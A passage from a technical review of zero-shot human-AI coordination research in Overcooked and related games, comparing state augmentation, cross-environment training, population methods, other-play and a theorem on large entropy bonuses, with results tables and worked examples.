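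The reward therefore encourages the agent to behave differently under different skills, but does not encourage randomness within each skill. Ahmad and colleagues report that their agent did better than earlier methods when paired with new simulated partners, a human proxy and people. Their agent differs from those methods in its memory, its two levels and its reward, so the results do not isolate the effect of the partner population. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, also from 2026, varies the kitchens as well as the partners.

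## How much of the failure comes from unfamiliar states?

An agent that trains with a clumsy partner gets used to both a new kind of partner and new situations. Researchers can separate the two effects by keeping the same partner and changing the states in which training games start.

### Unit tests for cooks

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed unit testing from software engineering. In a unit test, a programmer writes down an unusual input and the correct output, then checks whether the program produces it. Knott and colleagues put Overcooked agents in situations where the right action is obvious to a person, and checked whether the agents took it within a time limit. They had first tried to judge robustness by having people play with the agents, but people's play varied so much that a clear result would have needed a huge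 sample.

They wrote ten kinds of test, which fall into three groups:

- State tests have a correct response that hardly depends on the partner. For example, a finished soup is sitting on a counter and the agent should deliver it, or the agent is holding something useless and should put it down.
- Partner tests depend on what the other cook is doing. In one, the partner insists on carrying a soup through the square where the agent is standing, so the agent should move.
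- Memory tests require the agent to notice over time what sort of partner it has. The partner stands still or moves at random, and the agent should take over its jobs.

None of the trained agents passed more than 65 per cent of the tests, although all had trained with models of people and not just with copies of themselves. The tests were not too hard, since a hand-written planner, which needs no training, passed 86 per cent of the state tests and 95 per cent of the partner tests at its most capable setting.

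Average scores can hide this sort of weakness. When Knott and colleagues tested their human models, the best cloned humans passed 21 per cent of the state tests, while versions of the planner fitted to human play passed 81 per cent. Yet the two groups' average game scores were close, at 71.8 and 77.7.

Knott and colleagues used states recorded in games between people as starting points for training games, a technique they call diverse starts. The agents then did better on nearly every group of tests, but their scores with new human models stayed the same if they had trained with clones and fell if they had trained with planners.

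One possible reason is that the new human models were clones and planners too. The agents had probably already seen most situations that such partners create, so the extra practice prepared them for rare situations and took time away from ordinary play. Knott and colleagues compare the result to image recognition, where making a program robust to deliberately misleading pictures can lower its accuracy on normal ones. They also note that games between two people may not contain the states that arise when a person plays with an agent.

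Knott and colleagues also found that, without diverse starts, agents trained with a single planner did better on the state tests than agents trained with a single clone. This advantage disappeared when the agents had diverse starts. They suspect that diverse starts already supplied everything the planner had added. If they are right, the planner helped on these tests because of the situations it led to, and the agent could get the same benefit from diverse starts instead.

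Training with 20 clones instead of one improved both the test results and the game scores, but training with 20 planners usually made no difference or did harm. The clones differed only in their random seeds, whereas the planners had very different settings. Knott and colleagues suggest that so much variety made the task too hard to learn.

### A guessing game with nothing to agree on

The unit tests show that agents fail in unfamiliar states, but they can't show how many points agents lose with a new partner as a result. Gessler and colleagues tried to measure that loss. They list three reasons why a score might drop when strangers play together: training may have stopped at a poor strategy, the policies may work well only in familiar states, or the agents may follow incompatible conventions. They regard only the last as a true coordination problem.

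They invented the Button Game to show that strangers can fail without any such conflict. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Bob sees a row of light bulbs and guesses which animal she saw. The buttons are numbered from zero, and pressing button a lights bulb 2a for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. Button 3, for instance, lights bulb 6 for a cat and bulb 7 for a dog. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.

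Bob only needs to check whether the number is even or odd. Alice can press any button, so the players have nothing to agree on.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each situation. All the players did well with their training partners but not with players from other pairs. A Bob whose partner always presses button 3 gets all his practice with bulbs 6 and 7. When a new partner presses button 5, bulb 10 or 11 lights up, and he has never learned what to do. The researchers then trained another Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. This Bob had seen every bulb and got a perfect score with every partner.

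In Yan and colleagues' game with rows and columns, a noisy partner helped by favouring one convention over the others. The Button Game has no convention to favour, and the random partner helps only by lighting more bulbs. If agents improve after training with a noisy partner, the improvement alone therefore doesn't show which of these effects caused it.

The Button Game also makes coverage look easier than it is. With ten buttons, a partner that presses a random button in a tenth of rounds lights each unfamiliar bulb about once in 200 rounds. That is plenty in a game with 20 bulbs, but it may be far too little in a kitchen, where reaching some situations takes several unusual moves in a row.

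### Starting in the middle of another pair's game

For Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues solved this problem by collecting the unusual situations and starting games from them, which they call state augmentation. They trained ten agents in each of the five standard kitchens as follows:

1. Play a number of games with every pairing of the ten agents.
2. Store every tenth state from these games.
3. Train each agent in self-play, starting each game from a randomly chosen stored state.
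4. Empty the store and repeat, for ten rounds in all.

Suppose one agent in Forced Coordination always passes onions over the left end of the shared counter, while another expects them at the right end. When the two play together, onions pile up on the left. The second agent later starts some of its own training games with onions there, and can learn to pick them up.

The two agents never train together, so neither can adjust to the other's habits. Ten more agents learned through ordinary self-play, with the same network, settings and number of training steps. Both groups had an entropy coefficient of 0.04, so a stronger entropy bonus cannot explain any difference between them.

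The table shows average scores over 500 games per pairing. Because of rounding, the gap sometimes differs by a point from the scores shown.

| Kitchen | Ordinary training: own partner | Stranger | Gap | State augmentation: own partner | Stranger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
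| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

### Does the gap nearly close?

Gessler and colleagues say that state augmentation nearly closes the gap in all the kitchens, and they conclude that Overcooked is not a suitable test of zero-shot coordination. Their strongest evidence comes from Forced Coordination, where the gap fell from 61 points to 8. Scores with the agents' own partners hardly changed, so the gap did not shrink simply because the agents got better at the game. After ordinary training, some pairs of agents that had not trained together averaged less than one soup per game in this kitchen, but no pair did that badly after state augmentation.

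The claim is too strong for Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. State augmentation removed about 40 per cent of the gap in Coordination Ring and 58 per cent in Counter Circuit, leaving gaps of 71 and 44 points. The other two kitchens had almost no gap to begin with.

However, some of the remaining gap may come from differences in skill rather than coordination. In Coordination Ring, about half the agents stayed near the old self-play score, while some found a faster strategy that scores around 300 points. Suppose five agents score 215 with their own partners and five score 323, which would give the average of 269. If a mixed pair can only go as fast as its slower member, even perfectly compatible agents would average only 239 with strangers. Differences in skill would then account for 30 of the 71 points.

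Self-play scores also improved, so part of the gain with strangers may have come from better training in general. In Coordination Ring, scores rose by 102 points with strangers and by 55 with the agents' own partners. An agent that starts a game with a full pot gets its first reward sooner and can practise the last steps of the task, which could help it with any partner.

It is also hard to separate failures caused by unfamiliar states from failures caused by conflicting conventions. Gessler and colleagues think that Coordination Ring probably has two equally good strategies, and that agents fail because a partner using the other strategy takes them into unfamiliar states. But two equally good, incompatible strategies, such as moving clockwise or anticlockwise, are also a standard example of conflicting conventions.

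They would reply that the cooks in the original game can see everything, so an agent that meets a partner coming the other way can adapt if it knows how to continue from there. Conventions should then cause trouble only when the two cooks choose moves that clash immediately, like two people who keep stepping aside in the same direction. On this view, an agent that has practised in enough states no longer needs the convention, because it can fit in with whatever its partner is doing. State augmentation may have worked this way. If it did, it both widened coverage and weakened conventions, and we can't tell from the scores which mattered more.

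### Whose states were they?

The stored states came from the same ten agents that later served as test partners. Each agent had therefore practised in situations its future partners create, an advantage it would not have with a real stranger. The agents also shared one store, so their training was not fully independent. Starting from the same states could have pushed all ten towards similar habits, even though they never played together during training.

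A stricter test would be to train two groups of ten agents, each group with its own store, and then pair agents from different groups. If scores in Forced Coordination stayed near 193, the agents would have learned to cope with unfamiliar partners in general, whereas a fall back towards 138 would mean they had learned mainly to cope with partners from their own group.

The experiment also involved no people or human proxies, so it could miss failures that people cause. In Cramped Room, Gessler and colleagues' agents lost almost nothing when paired with unfamiliar agents, but Carroll and colleagues' agents can get stuck there when a person leaves plates on several counters. If none of the ten agents ever does this, the store will not contain such a state, and state augmentation will not prepare an agent for it.

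Knott and colleagues used states that people had created, but they measured average scores with partners much like those the agents had trained with. A study could combine the two designs by training agents in self-play from human-created states and then testing them with people.

The size of the gap also varies between projects. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* used ordinary self-play as a baseline, again with ten agents per kitchen. In Forced Coordination, the baseline agents scored 200 with their own partners, about the same as Gessler and colleagues' agents, but only 10 with strangers, compared with 138 for Gessler and colleagues' agents. In Cramped Room, the baseline agents scored 253 with their own partners and 187 with strangers, so there was a gap even in the simplest kitchen.

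The entropy coefficient in that project was 0.01, a quarter of Gessler and colleagues' value. The network and the length of training also differed, so the smaller bonus may not explain the larger gap. State augmentation removed 87 per cent of the gap in Forced Coordination, but that result comes from one set of agents that were already fairly compatible. The method might have closed a larger or smaller share of the gap with the agents in that project.

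### When only one cook knows the recipe

Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original kitchens mostly test coverage, so they built a new version of the game, OvercookedV2, in which coverage should not be enough. Each cook starts in a random place and sees only two squares in every direction. There are two possible soups, each made from three units of one ingredient, and a sign shows which to make. Only one cook can get close enough to read it. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20, so guessing at random earns nothing on average.

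The informed cook therefore has to tell the other one what to make. There are three types of kitchen, each in a simple and a harder version:

- Grounded Coordination has a button that displays the recipe to the other cook, but pressing it costs points.
- Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button. The cooks receive a signal after each correct delivery, which they can use to work out what a partner's hints mean.
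- Demo Cook has neither. The informed cook has to show what is wanted by what it does, for example by putting the right ingredient in a pot.

Gessler and colleagues compared self-play with state augmentation, Fictitious Co-Play and a method called other-play, which randomly swaps the names of the two ingredients for each cook during training so that a code cannot depend on those names. These are the average scores with strangers:

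| Kitchen | Self-play | State augmentation | Other-play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

In the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen, agents trained with state augmentation averaged 156 points with their own partners and −17 with strangers. A cook who ignored its partner and made the two soups in turn would average zero, according to Gessler and colleagues, so the strangers would have done better by not trying to communicate. Agents trained with state augmentation did score higher with strangers than those trained with ordinary self-play, which averaged −55, but scores varied so much between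 pairings (standard deviations of 115 and 124) that the difference is weak evidence of improvement.

Fictitious Co-Play had the best average score with strangers in both Grounded Coordination kitchens and both Test-Time Protocol kitchens. But its agents scored poorly even with their own partners, averaging 64 points in the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen, compared with 154 for self-play. Its gap there was only 22 points, so a small gap can mean that an agent is mediocre with everybody. Gessler and colleagues suggest that a larger population might have helped. They used 24 partners (eight agents, each saved at three stages), whereas Strouse and colleagues used 96.

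The methods also had different entropy coefficients: 0.01 for self-play and state augmentation, 0.02 for other-play and 0.04 for Fictitious Co-Play. Other-play trained for longer, and Fictitious Co-Play had a higher learning rate. Some of the differences between methods may therefore come from the entropy bonus or from other settings. Self-play and state augmentation had the same settings, so this problem does not affect the comparison between them.

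### Why a familiar signal can still be misread

In recordings of the games, Gessler and colleagues saw self-play pairs use private codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With a partner who used a different code, agents stopped working or kept delivering the wrong soup.

Suppose a cook's training partner puts an onion on the middle counter 95 per cent of the time when the recipe is onion soup, and 5 per cent of the time when it is broccoli soup. If both recipes are equally common, an onion there means a 0.95 probability of onion soup. With a stranger who uses the opposite code, the probability is 0.05. The cook sees the same kitchen in both cases, but the stranger has a different reason for putting the onion there, and the cook cannot learn that reason by practising in the same kitchen with a copy of itself.

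With state augmentation, the cook may even learn to ignore an onion that is already on the counter when a game starts. A stored state includes the recipe, and if half the agents use each code, that onion doesn't help predict the soup. But the cook's partner is a copy of itself and soon sends a new signal in their shared code, so the cook can still learn to rely completely on onions placed during the game.

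The button in the Grounded Coordination kitchens shows the recipe to any partner, including one that doesn't know the first cook's code. Self-play agents have little reason to press it, since they lose points by doing so and can use their own code without a penalty. Starting some games with the recipe on display would teach the second cook to read it, but would not give the first cook a reason to press the button.

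In Demo Cook, partners don't have to agree on what the signal means. Three onions in a pot make onion soup whoever put them there, so the signal is closer to an even-numbered bulb in the Button Game. If unfamiliar states are the main obstacle here, state augmentation should help more, and in the simple version it did. Scores with strangers rose from 36 to 112, and the gap shrank from 138 to 54. In the wide version, scores rose only from 40 to 60 and the gap barely changed, so a natural signal isn't always enough for state augmentation to work well.

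Other-play removes some codes but not all. It discourages a rule such as "stand on the left for onion soup", because the ingredient one cook sees as an onion may look like broccoli to the other. But "put out the ingredient we need" and "put out the ingredient we don't need" both still work when the names are swapped. If one agent had learned the first rule and its partner the second, they would make the wrong soup every time. This may be partly why other-play raised scores close to zero in the Grounded Coordination and Test-Time Protocol kitchens but seldom above it.

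An agent with memory could work out which code its partner is using during the game. If there are only two possible codes, it can make one soup and see whether the delivery signal appears, which loses it at most 20 points. All the agents in these kitchens had memory, but a self-play agent never needs this test in training because its partner always uses the same code. An agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play meets several codes, so it benefits from finding out which one its partner is using. This is consistent with its lead in the Test-Time Protocol kitchens, though its averages of 6 and 23 are still far below the 145 and 194 that self-play agents earned with their own partners.

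*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem with a simpler game, in which two players try to pick the same card out of five. Self-play agents learn to agree on a card in training but do no better than chance with new partners. Other-play rules out choices based on colour or position, which leaves agents with nothing to coordinate on, so they do no better than chance even with the partners they trained with.

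Benintendi and colleagues solve this by giving each agent a map of where its partner's network is attending and training both agents to attend to the same card. The agents then matched 87 per cent of the time with their own partners and 82 per cent with strangers. When the researchers kept the shared maps but dropped this training, matches fell back to chance. Sharing the maps was not enough without a signal that a stranger could interpret. All the partners were AI agents, so the experiment does not show whether people could use such a signal.

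The same paper reports much better scores with strangers in the simple Demo Cook kitchen. Ordinary self-play scored 104 instead of 36, and other-play scored 117 instead of 47. Gessler and colleagues had given each cook a map of the whole kitchen with everything out of sight left blank. Benintendi and colleagues centred the view on the cook, so that a pot two squares to the right looks the same wherever the cook stands.

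They attribute the gain for other-play to this change, and say that the old view let agents form extra conventions based on fixed positions. The new view also makes fewer situations unfamiliar, because what a cook learns in one part of the kitchen applies in another. The networks also differed, and Benintendi and colleagues treat the earlier other-play score only as a reference. Even so, a score of 104 is close to the 112 that Gessler and colleagues achieved with state augmentation, and these self-play agents never started a game from another pair's states.

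## Can varied environments replace varied partners?

State augmentation gives an agent unfamiliar starting points within one kitchen. A more drastic approach is to change the kitchen itself. An agent may not need varied partners if it can work with strangers after practising only with copies of itself in a new kitchen every game.

### Ten thousand levels or eight partners

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) studied varied environments and varied partners in separate experiments. They used four games: Overcooked, Capture the Flag, an eight-player traffic game and a game about harvesting apples without using them all up.

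The researchers trained agents in self-play on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated levels and tested them on 100 new ones. The difference between scores on the training levels and the new ones shrank as the number of training levels rose, and was close to zero at about 1,000. They also paired Overcooked agents from different training runs. In new kitchens, a pair did better the more kitchens either agent had trained in. But in a kitchen that all the agents knew, the best scores came from agents that had trained in 100 or 1,000 kitchens rather than 10,000.

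To test the effect of varied partners, McKee and colleagues trained groups of one, two, four or eight agents on a single level. Larger groups produced better agents in Overcooked and Capture the Flag, and adding a second agent helped the most. Group size made no difference in the other two games. The researchers never trained large groups of Overcooked agents in many kitchens, so they could not say whether one kind of variety can replace the other. They also didn't test any of the agents with people.

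### A new kitchen for every game

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tried to replace varied partners altogether. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains one agent in self-play across a huge range of kitchens. A program generates each kitchen as follows:

1. Take the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and remove everything else.
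2. Put an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving counter where a cook can reach them.
3. Add a second one of each on any free stretch of wall.
4. Put the cooks in random places, one on each side if a wall divides the kitchen.
5. Half the time, rotate the kitchen by 90 degrees.

The program can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. Each agent trains for 3 billion steps, or 15 million games if a game lasts 200 steps, so it almost never sees the same kitchen twice.

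Jha and colleagues kept the five standard kitchens for testing, and their program rejects any training kitchen that has the same equipment in the same places. However, the agent has already practised between the same walls, so this is an easier test than a kitchen with an unfamiliar floor plan. Only the arrangement of the equipment is new.

### Did the agents work with strangers?

The comparison agents were specialists, each trained in one standard kitchen by ordinary self-play, Fictitious Co-Play or E3T, the method with the noisy partner. Jha and colleagues trained six agents with each method in each kitchen, also for 3 billion steps. They also fine-tuned a trained CEC agent with another 100 million steps of self-play in one of the test kitchens.

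When paired with unfamiliar partners trained by the same method, CEC agents averaged 130.5 points across the five standard kitchens, more than any of the specialists, and fine-tuning raised their score further. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents scored zero. Fine-tuned CEC agents did worse there than those without fine-tuning, so they had lost some of their general ability.

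A good cross-play score may only mean that all six agents happen to share a habit, such as walking clockwise. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents trained by different methods. In those pairings, CEC did about as well as the population method, although it led in ordinary cross-play.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports an independent test of CEC with ten agents per method. The table gives average scores for three of the methods.

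| Kitchen | Self-play: own partner | Self-play: stranger | Fictitious Co-Play: stranger | CEC: own partner | CEC: stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 227 | 221 | 219 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 | 499 | 479 | 283 | 251 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 166 | 203 | 175 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 140 | 112 | 81 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 107 | 82 | 52 |

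CEC again did better with strangers than self-play, except in Asymmetric Advantages. In Forced Coordination, CEC agents kept 72 per cent of their score when they changed partners, while self-play agents kept 5 per cent. But CEC lost about 30 points with strangers in every kitchen except Cramped Room, and Fictitious Co-Play did better than CEC with strangers in four of the five kitchens.

CEC trained for 3 billion steps here too, compared with 30 million each for self-play and Fictitious Co-Play, so too little training cannot explain the disagreement. But the two projects may have used different versions of CEC. The second paper lists "5" as the number of generated environments, which could mean the five sets of walls or only five kitchens.

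The same paper's method, State-Blocked Coordination, varies the partner's behaviour without changing the kitchen. It trains partners that lose points for getting close to certain states, so they have to find other ways to do the job. The main agent, which doesn't have this penalty, plays half its games with these partners and half with copies of itself. With strangers, it scored 316 in Coordination Ring and 168 in Counter Circuit, far more than CEC, after a hundredth as many training steps as CEC.

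This method also uses E3T's random partner moves and predictor, but without the blocked partners its Counter Circuit score fell to 38, the same as E3T's. The method was tuned separately for each kitchen, which probably gave it some advantage. Still, the result suggests that an agent trained in only one kitchen can learn to work with strangers there, provided its training partners do the job in sufficiently different ways.

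### Lower scores, happier partners

Jha and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, a site for paid studies. Half played in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring, the two kitchens the researchers considered hardest. Each person played 200-step games with the different agents in random order and answered seven questions after each one.

People scored higher with CEC, which trained on kitchens drawn from billions of possible layouts but never on the test kitchen, than with Fictitious Co-Play (p < .001). They scored highest with E3T, which trained only in the test kitchen, using a noisy partner and a predictor. The fine-tuned version of CEC also scored lower than E3T, so unfamiliarity with the kitchen cannot be the only reason for the gap.

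People rated CEC the most adaptable, most consistent and least frustrating partner, and they bumped into it least often. They also rated the fine-tuned version significantly higher than E3T (p < .01).

Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC's tendency to adapt may have lowered its score. It gets out of people's way even when this slows the team down, and it may go along with a poor strategy that a specialist would ignore. But an agent that does less work also has fewer chances to collide with anyone. Counting collisions per soup, as the state-blocking study did, would help to distinguish giving way from inactivity.

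### Varied partners in varied kitchens

Jha and colleagues combined both kinds of variety by training CEC with E3T's noisy partner, which moved at random half the time. The average score with strangers in the standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. Learning was much slower, and the researchers suspect that the combination needs a larger network and longer training.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, written by a group that includes two members of the CEC team, describes a more successful combination called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). CECP first trains six partners by CEC and saves each one at an early, a middle and a late stage, which gives a population of 18. A new agent then trains with these partners, which no longer learn, in generated kitchens. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on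 what its partner is about to do.

CECP completes a set of four methods:

| Training partners | One kitchen | Many kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the agent | Self-play | CEC |
| A varied population | Fictitious Co-Play | CECP |

The researchers first compared the four methods in a simple foraging game, in which two players earn a reward by meeting at either of two goals. All four did well with familiar partners and goal positions. When the goals moved, self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed. CEC coped with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, it earned about half as much as CECP, so varied environments did not replace varied partners in this game.

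In Overcooked, CECP had the highest average score with strangers and with human proxies in the five standard kitchens, although it had not trained in them. In a later test, 73 people each played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, with one 200-step game for each of six kinds of agent. Across the two kitchens, people scored significantly more with CECP than with any other agent, including CEC and Fictitious Co-Play. They also found it more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in their way.

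E3T was not one of the six, although it had scored higher than CEC with people in the same two kitchens. The study therefore shows that CECP improves on CEC, but not that it beats the best specialist.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the partners. Unlike CEC, CECP has a varied population, partners that have stopped learning, and a prediction task. Of these, the researchers removed only the prediction task, and cross-play scores clearly fell. They did not add prediction to CEC or to Fictitious Co-Play, so the four methods are not a controlled comparison. CECP also uses more training in total, with 18 billion steps for the six partners and 3 billion for the final agent. CEC trains for only 3 billion steps, and Jha and colleagues report that it was still improving when they stopped.

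### Habits that survive a change of kitchen

The researchers also checked whether the CEC agents in the partner population had developed different habits. They placed each agent in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, holding an onion. Some tended to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. In Counter Circuit, they placed each agent below the right-hand pot, facing left and holding an onion. Some preferred to move left, while others turned to the pot or used it.

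They then measured these differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if all the agents behave alike. The average over the five kitchens was 0.299 for eight CEC agents and 0.309 for eight agents from the Fictitious Co-Play population, which had each trained in one kitchen. The comparison is rough because the researchers tested each group in states from its own games, but there is little sign that training in many kitchens made the agents behave more alike.

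This makes sense if a habit works in every kitchen. "Use the top pot" is useless when both pots are on the left, but "walk clockwise" works in any ring-shaped kitchen, wherever the pots are. Similarly, a pair of robots that have to swerve left or right could train on many different roads and still settle on one side, because the same side works on all of them.

Another experiment by Jha and colleagues fits this explanation. Two players start on opposite sides of an open grid and earn points while they stand on different green squares. After training with the squares and starting places shuffled every game, CEC agents scored 0.931 with strangers, close to the 0.955 that a perfectly responsive player would get. The researchers then added a pair of pink squares that worked equally well. On a layout with both colours, CEC's score fell to 0.404, still above Fictitious Co-Play (0.251) and self-play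 (0.083). Shuffling the squares stops a rule like "go up" from working reliably, but "go to green" still works in every layout. Jha and colleagues did not test whether the agents had learned such rules.

Gessler and colleagues argue that an agent with wide enough experience can adjust to its partner. If so, agents with different habits need not lose many points when paired. Results from Coordination Ring offer some support. CEC agents differ in which way they go there, but in the independent test they lost only 28 points with strangers, compared with 246 for self-play agents. They still seem to have conventions, but wider experience may have made those conventions less important.

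CECP agents also adapt to their partner. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the top pot has two onions and the right-hand pot has one. With a skilled partner, a CECP agent tends to put its onion in the nearer, right-hand pot, apparently counting on the partner to bring the last one. With a beginner, it more often completes the soup in the top pot. The kitchen looks the same in both cases, so the agent must be using what it has seen of its partner earlier in the game. To learn this, it needs practice with partners of different skill as well as state coverage.

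### What a gain from new kitchens can mean

Besides affecting coverage, changing the kitchen makes habits tied to one kitchen useless. A self-play agent that always trains in the same kitchen can learn to go to the third square from the left and interact. When the pot moves every game, the agent has to learn to find it. Jha and colleagues think this more general understanding of the task helps CEC agents work with strangers.

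Jha and colleagues mapped where agents spent their time in Counter Circuit. Self-play agents mostly followed a fixed route and seemed to visit at most one pot. A CEC agent covered the kitchen more evenly and spent most of its time near the equipment, including both pots. This could be because it had learned wider coverage or because it had no favourite pot, and the map would look the same in either case. They point out that an agent moving at random would also cover the kitchen evenly.

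Memory matters too, since CEC agents without it failed to learn properly even in self-play. But the self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents used the same network as CEC, including its memory, so memory alone cannot explain CEC's advantage over them.

An experiment could isolate the effect of coverage by leaving the pots where they are and varying only the cooks' starting places and the items on the counters. This would add new states without making "use the top pot" any less useful. State augmentation in a single kitchen is close to this, but nobody has compared it with CEC using the same network and amount of training.

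None of these studies tested the effect of the entropy bonus. Jha and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.005 for all their PPO agents, and the CECP agent had the same value. The independent test used 0.01 throughout. McKee and colleagues used another algorithm, V-MPO, and list no entropy coefficient among their settings.

CEC agents could have ended up more random than the specialists even with equal coefficients, and neither Jha and colleagues nor the CECP researchers report the entropy of the finished policies. But a coefficient of 0.005 is at the low end of what Overcooked researchers have used, so the gains from varied kitchens evidently do not require a large entropy bonus. Such a small bonus probably does little to stop a pair from settling on a clockwise or anticlockwise direction, and nobody has trained CEC agents with a larger one to see whether they would still split between the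 two.

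## Why can a larger entropy bonus make separately trained agents compatible?

Even after training in many kitchens, some agents preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. Forkel and colleagues tried to stop separate training runs from diverging like this by raising the entropy coefficient far above its usual value and then switching the agents to greedy play. They proved that, under idealised conditions, a large enough coefficient always makes the agents compatible. In practice, the method worked well in Hanabi and Overcooked but badly in some other games.

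### How a noisy partner favours the safe choice

One of their examples is a single-move game. Two players each choose A, B or C without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the number in the table.

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Choose B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Choose C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two players who practise together will agree on A or B and earn 2. Strangers cannot know which of the two the other has learned, so they gain 2 points half the time and lose 2 the other half. Their average is zero, which is less than the 1 point that C always earns.

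The best choice depends on how predictable the partner is. If the partner chooses uniformly at random, A and B each earn (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3, while C earns 1. A is better than C only if the partner chooses A more than three times as often as B. Without a bonus, a pair can easily pass that threshold, because one player's slight preference for A gives the other a reason to prefer A too. A large bonus keeps both players too random for these preferences to build up.

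The table shows where training settles for three values of the entropy coefficient α, calculated from the rule that action probabilities are proportional to exp(value/α). In the first two rows, another training run is equally likely to favour B.

| α | Chooses A | Chooses B | Chooses C | Greedy choice | Greedy score with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.09 | A | 0 on average |
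| 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.41 | A | 0 on average |
| 1.2 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.44 | C | 1 |

The change happens at a coefficient of about 1.10. Suppose both players choose A and B with probability x each, then drift slightly to x + d for A and x − d for B. A is now worth 8d more than B. The exponential rule turns this difference into a new drift of 4xd/α, so the drift shrinks only if α is greater than 4x. C is worth 2x more than A or B, so x must also satisfy (1 − 2x)/x = exp(2x/α). Setting α to 4x in this equation gives the threshold, α = 4/(2 + √e), or about 1.10, where x is about 0.27. This agrees with the experiment by Forkel and colleagues, who trained five pairs at each of six coefficients and put the threshold between 1.0 and 1.2.

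Above the threshold, agents still earn more by playing greedily. At α = 1.2, two agents that sample their actions both avoid C in 31 per cent of games and earn nothing on average in those games, so they average 0.69 overall. If they play greedily, they always choose C and earn 1.

### Why there is always a high enough coefficient

The theorem extends this result to every cooperative game with a finite number of situations, actions and steps. Each game has a threshold for the entropy bonus, above which training reaches the same policy from any starting point. That policy also respects the game's symmetries, so it treats A and B alike in the earlier example.

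The proof relies on the same contest as in the left-or-right game, where rewards push the scores of the actions apart and the bonus pulls them back towards zero. The push has an upper limit, but the pull grows with α. The argument then has four steps:

1. If a score is very large, the pull is stronger than any possible push. With a large α, every training run therefore ends up close to the uniform policy.
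2. With the bonus alone, the uniform policy is the only resting point, and training returns to it after any small disturbance.
3. Adding a small enough push from the rewards moves this resting point slightly. It does not create a second one nearby, and training still returns to it. Making α larger has the same effect as making the rewards smaller, so every run ends at this one point.
4. Swapping the names of A and B leaves the game unchanged, so it must turn a resting point into a resting point. There is only one, so the swap cannot change it, and A and B must have equal probabilities.

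Steps 1 to 3 make the agents compatible even in a game without symmetries. For example, the clockwise and anticlockwise routes through a kitchen may not be exact mirror images, but two agents with the same policy will still agree on a route.

The theorem assumes that each action in each situation has its own score, and that updates are exact and infinitely small. A real program uses a neural network and estimates its updates from a limited number of games. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to noisy updates, but the current version includes this extension only as a conjecture.

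The theorem also does not guarantee that the shared policy performs well. Two agents that always act uniformly at random are perfectly compatible, and a very large entropy coefficient produces nearly uniform policies. The method is useful only if the small remaining preferences favour good actions, which greedy play can then recover.

### Why rewarding later randomness removes the guarantee

The proof does not work for the maximum-entropy objective, which also rewards an agent for reaching situations where it can act randomly. Forkel and colleagues constructed a game in which this objective has two incompatible best solutions, however large the entropy coefficient is.

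A two-player version of the earlier game with two doors shows how this can happen. If both players pick the same door, each then presses one of ten meaningless buttons. Otherwise, the game ends. Nothing earns a reward, so players trained with the ordinary bonus choose each door half the time.

Under the maximum-entropy objective, picking the same door is worth 2α log 10, because each player can then choose at random among ten buttons. The action probabilities depend on this value divided by α, so α cancels out. Whether α is 0.01 or 1,000, one pair will settle on picking the left door about 99 per cent of the time, and another pair will settle on the right.

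A larger α makes everything else in the game less important relative to entropy, whether the agents are trained with the ordinary bonus or the maximum-entropy objective. Under the maximum-entropy objective, it also increases the difference in return between agreeing on a door and failing to agree.

### Using symmetries that the designer already knows

Other-play, which swapped the names of the ingredients in OvercookedV2, looks for symmetry-respecting policies without relying on noise. Hu and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for any game in which the designer can list the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. Formally, the agent maximises

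E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where J is the team's average score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ is a relabelling drawn at random from the list. In the game with A, B and C, the partner's A turns into B half the time. Choosing A then averages zero, so the agent learns to choose C.

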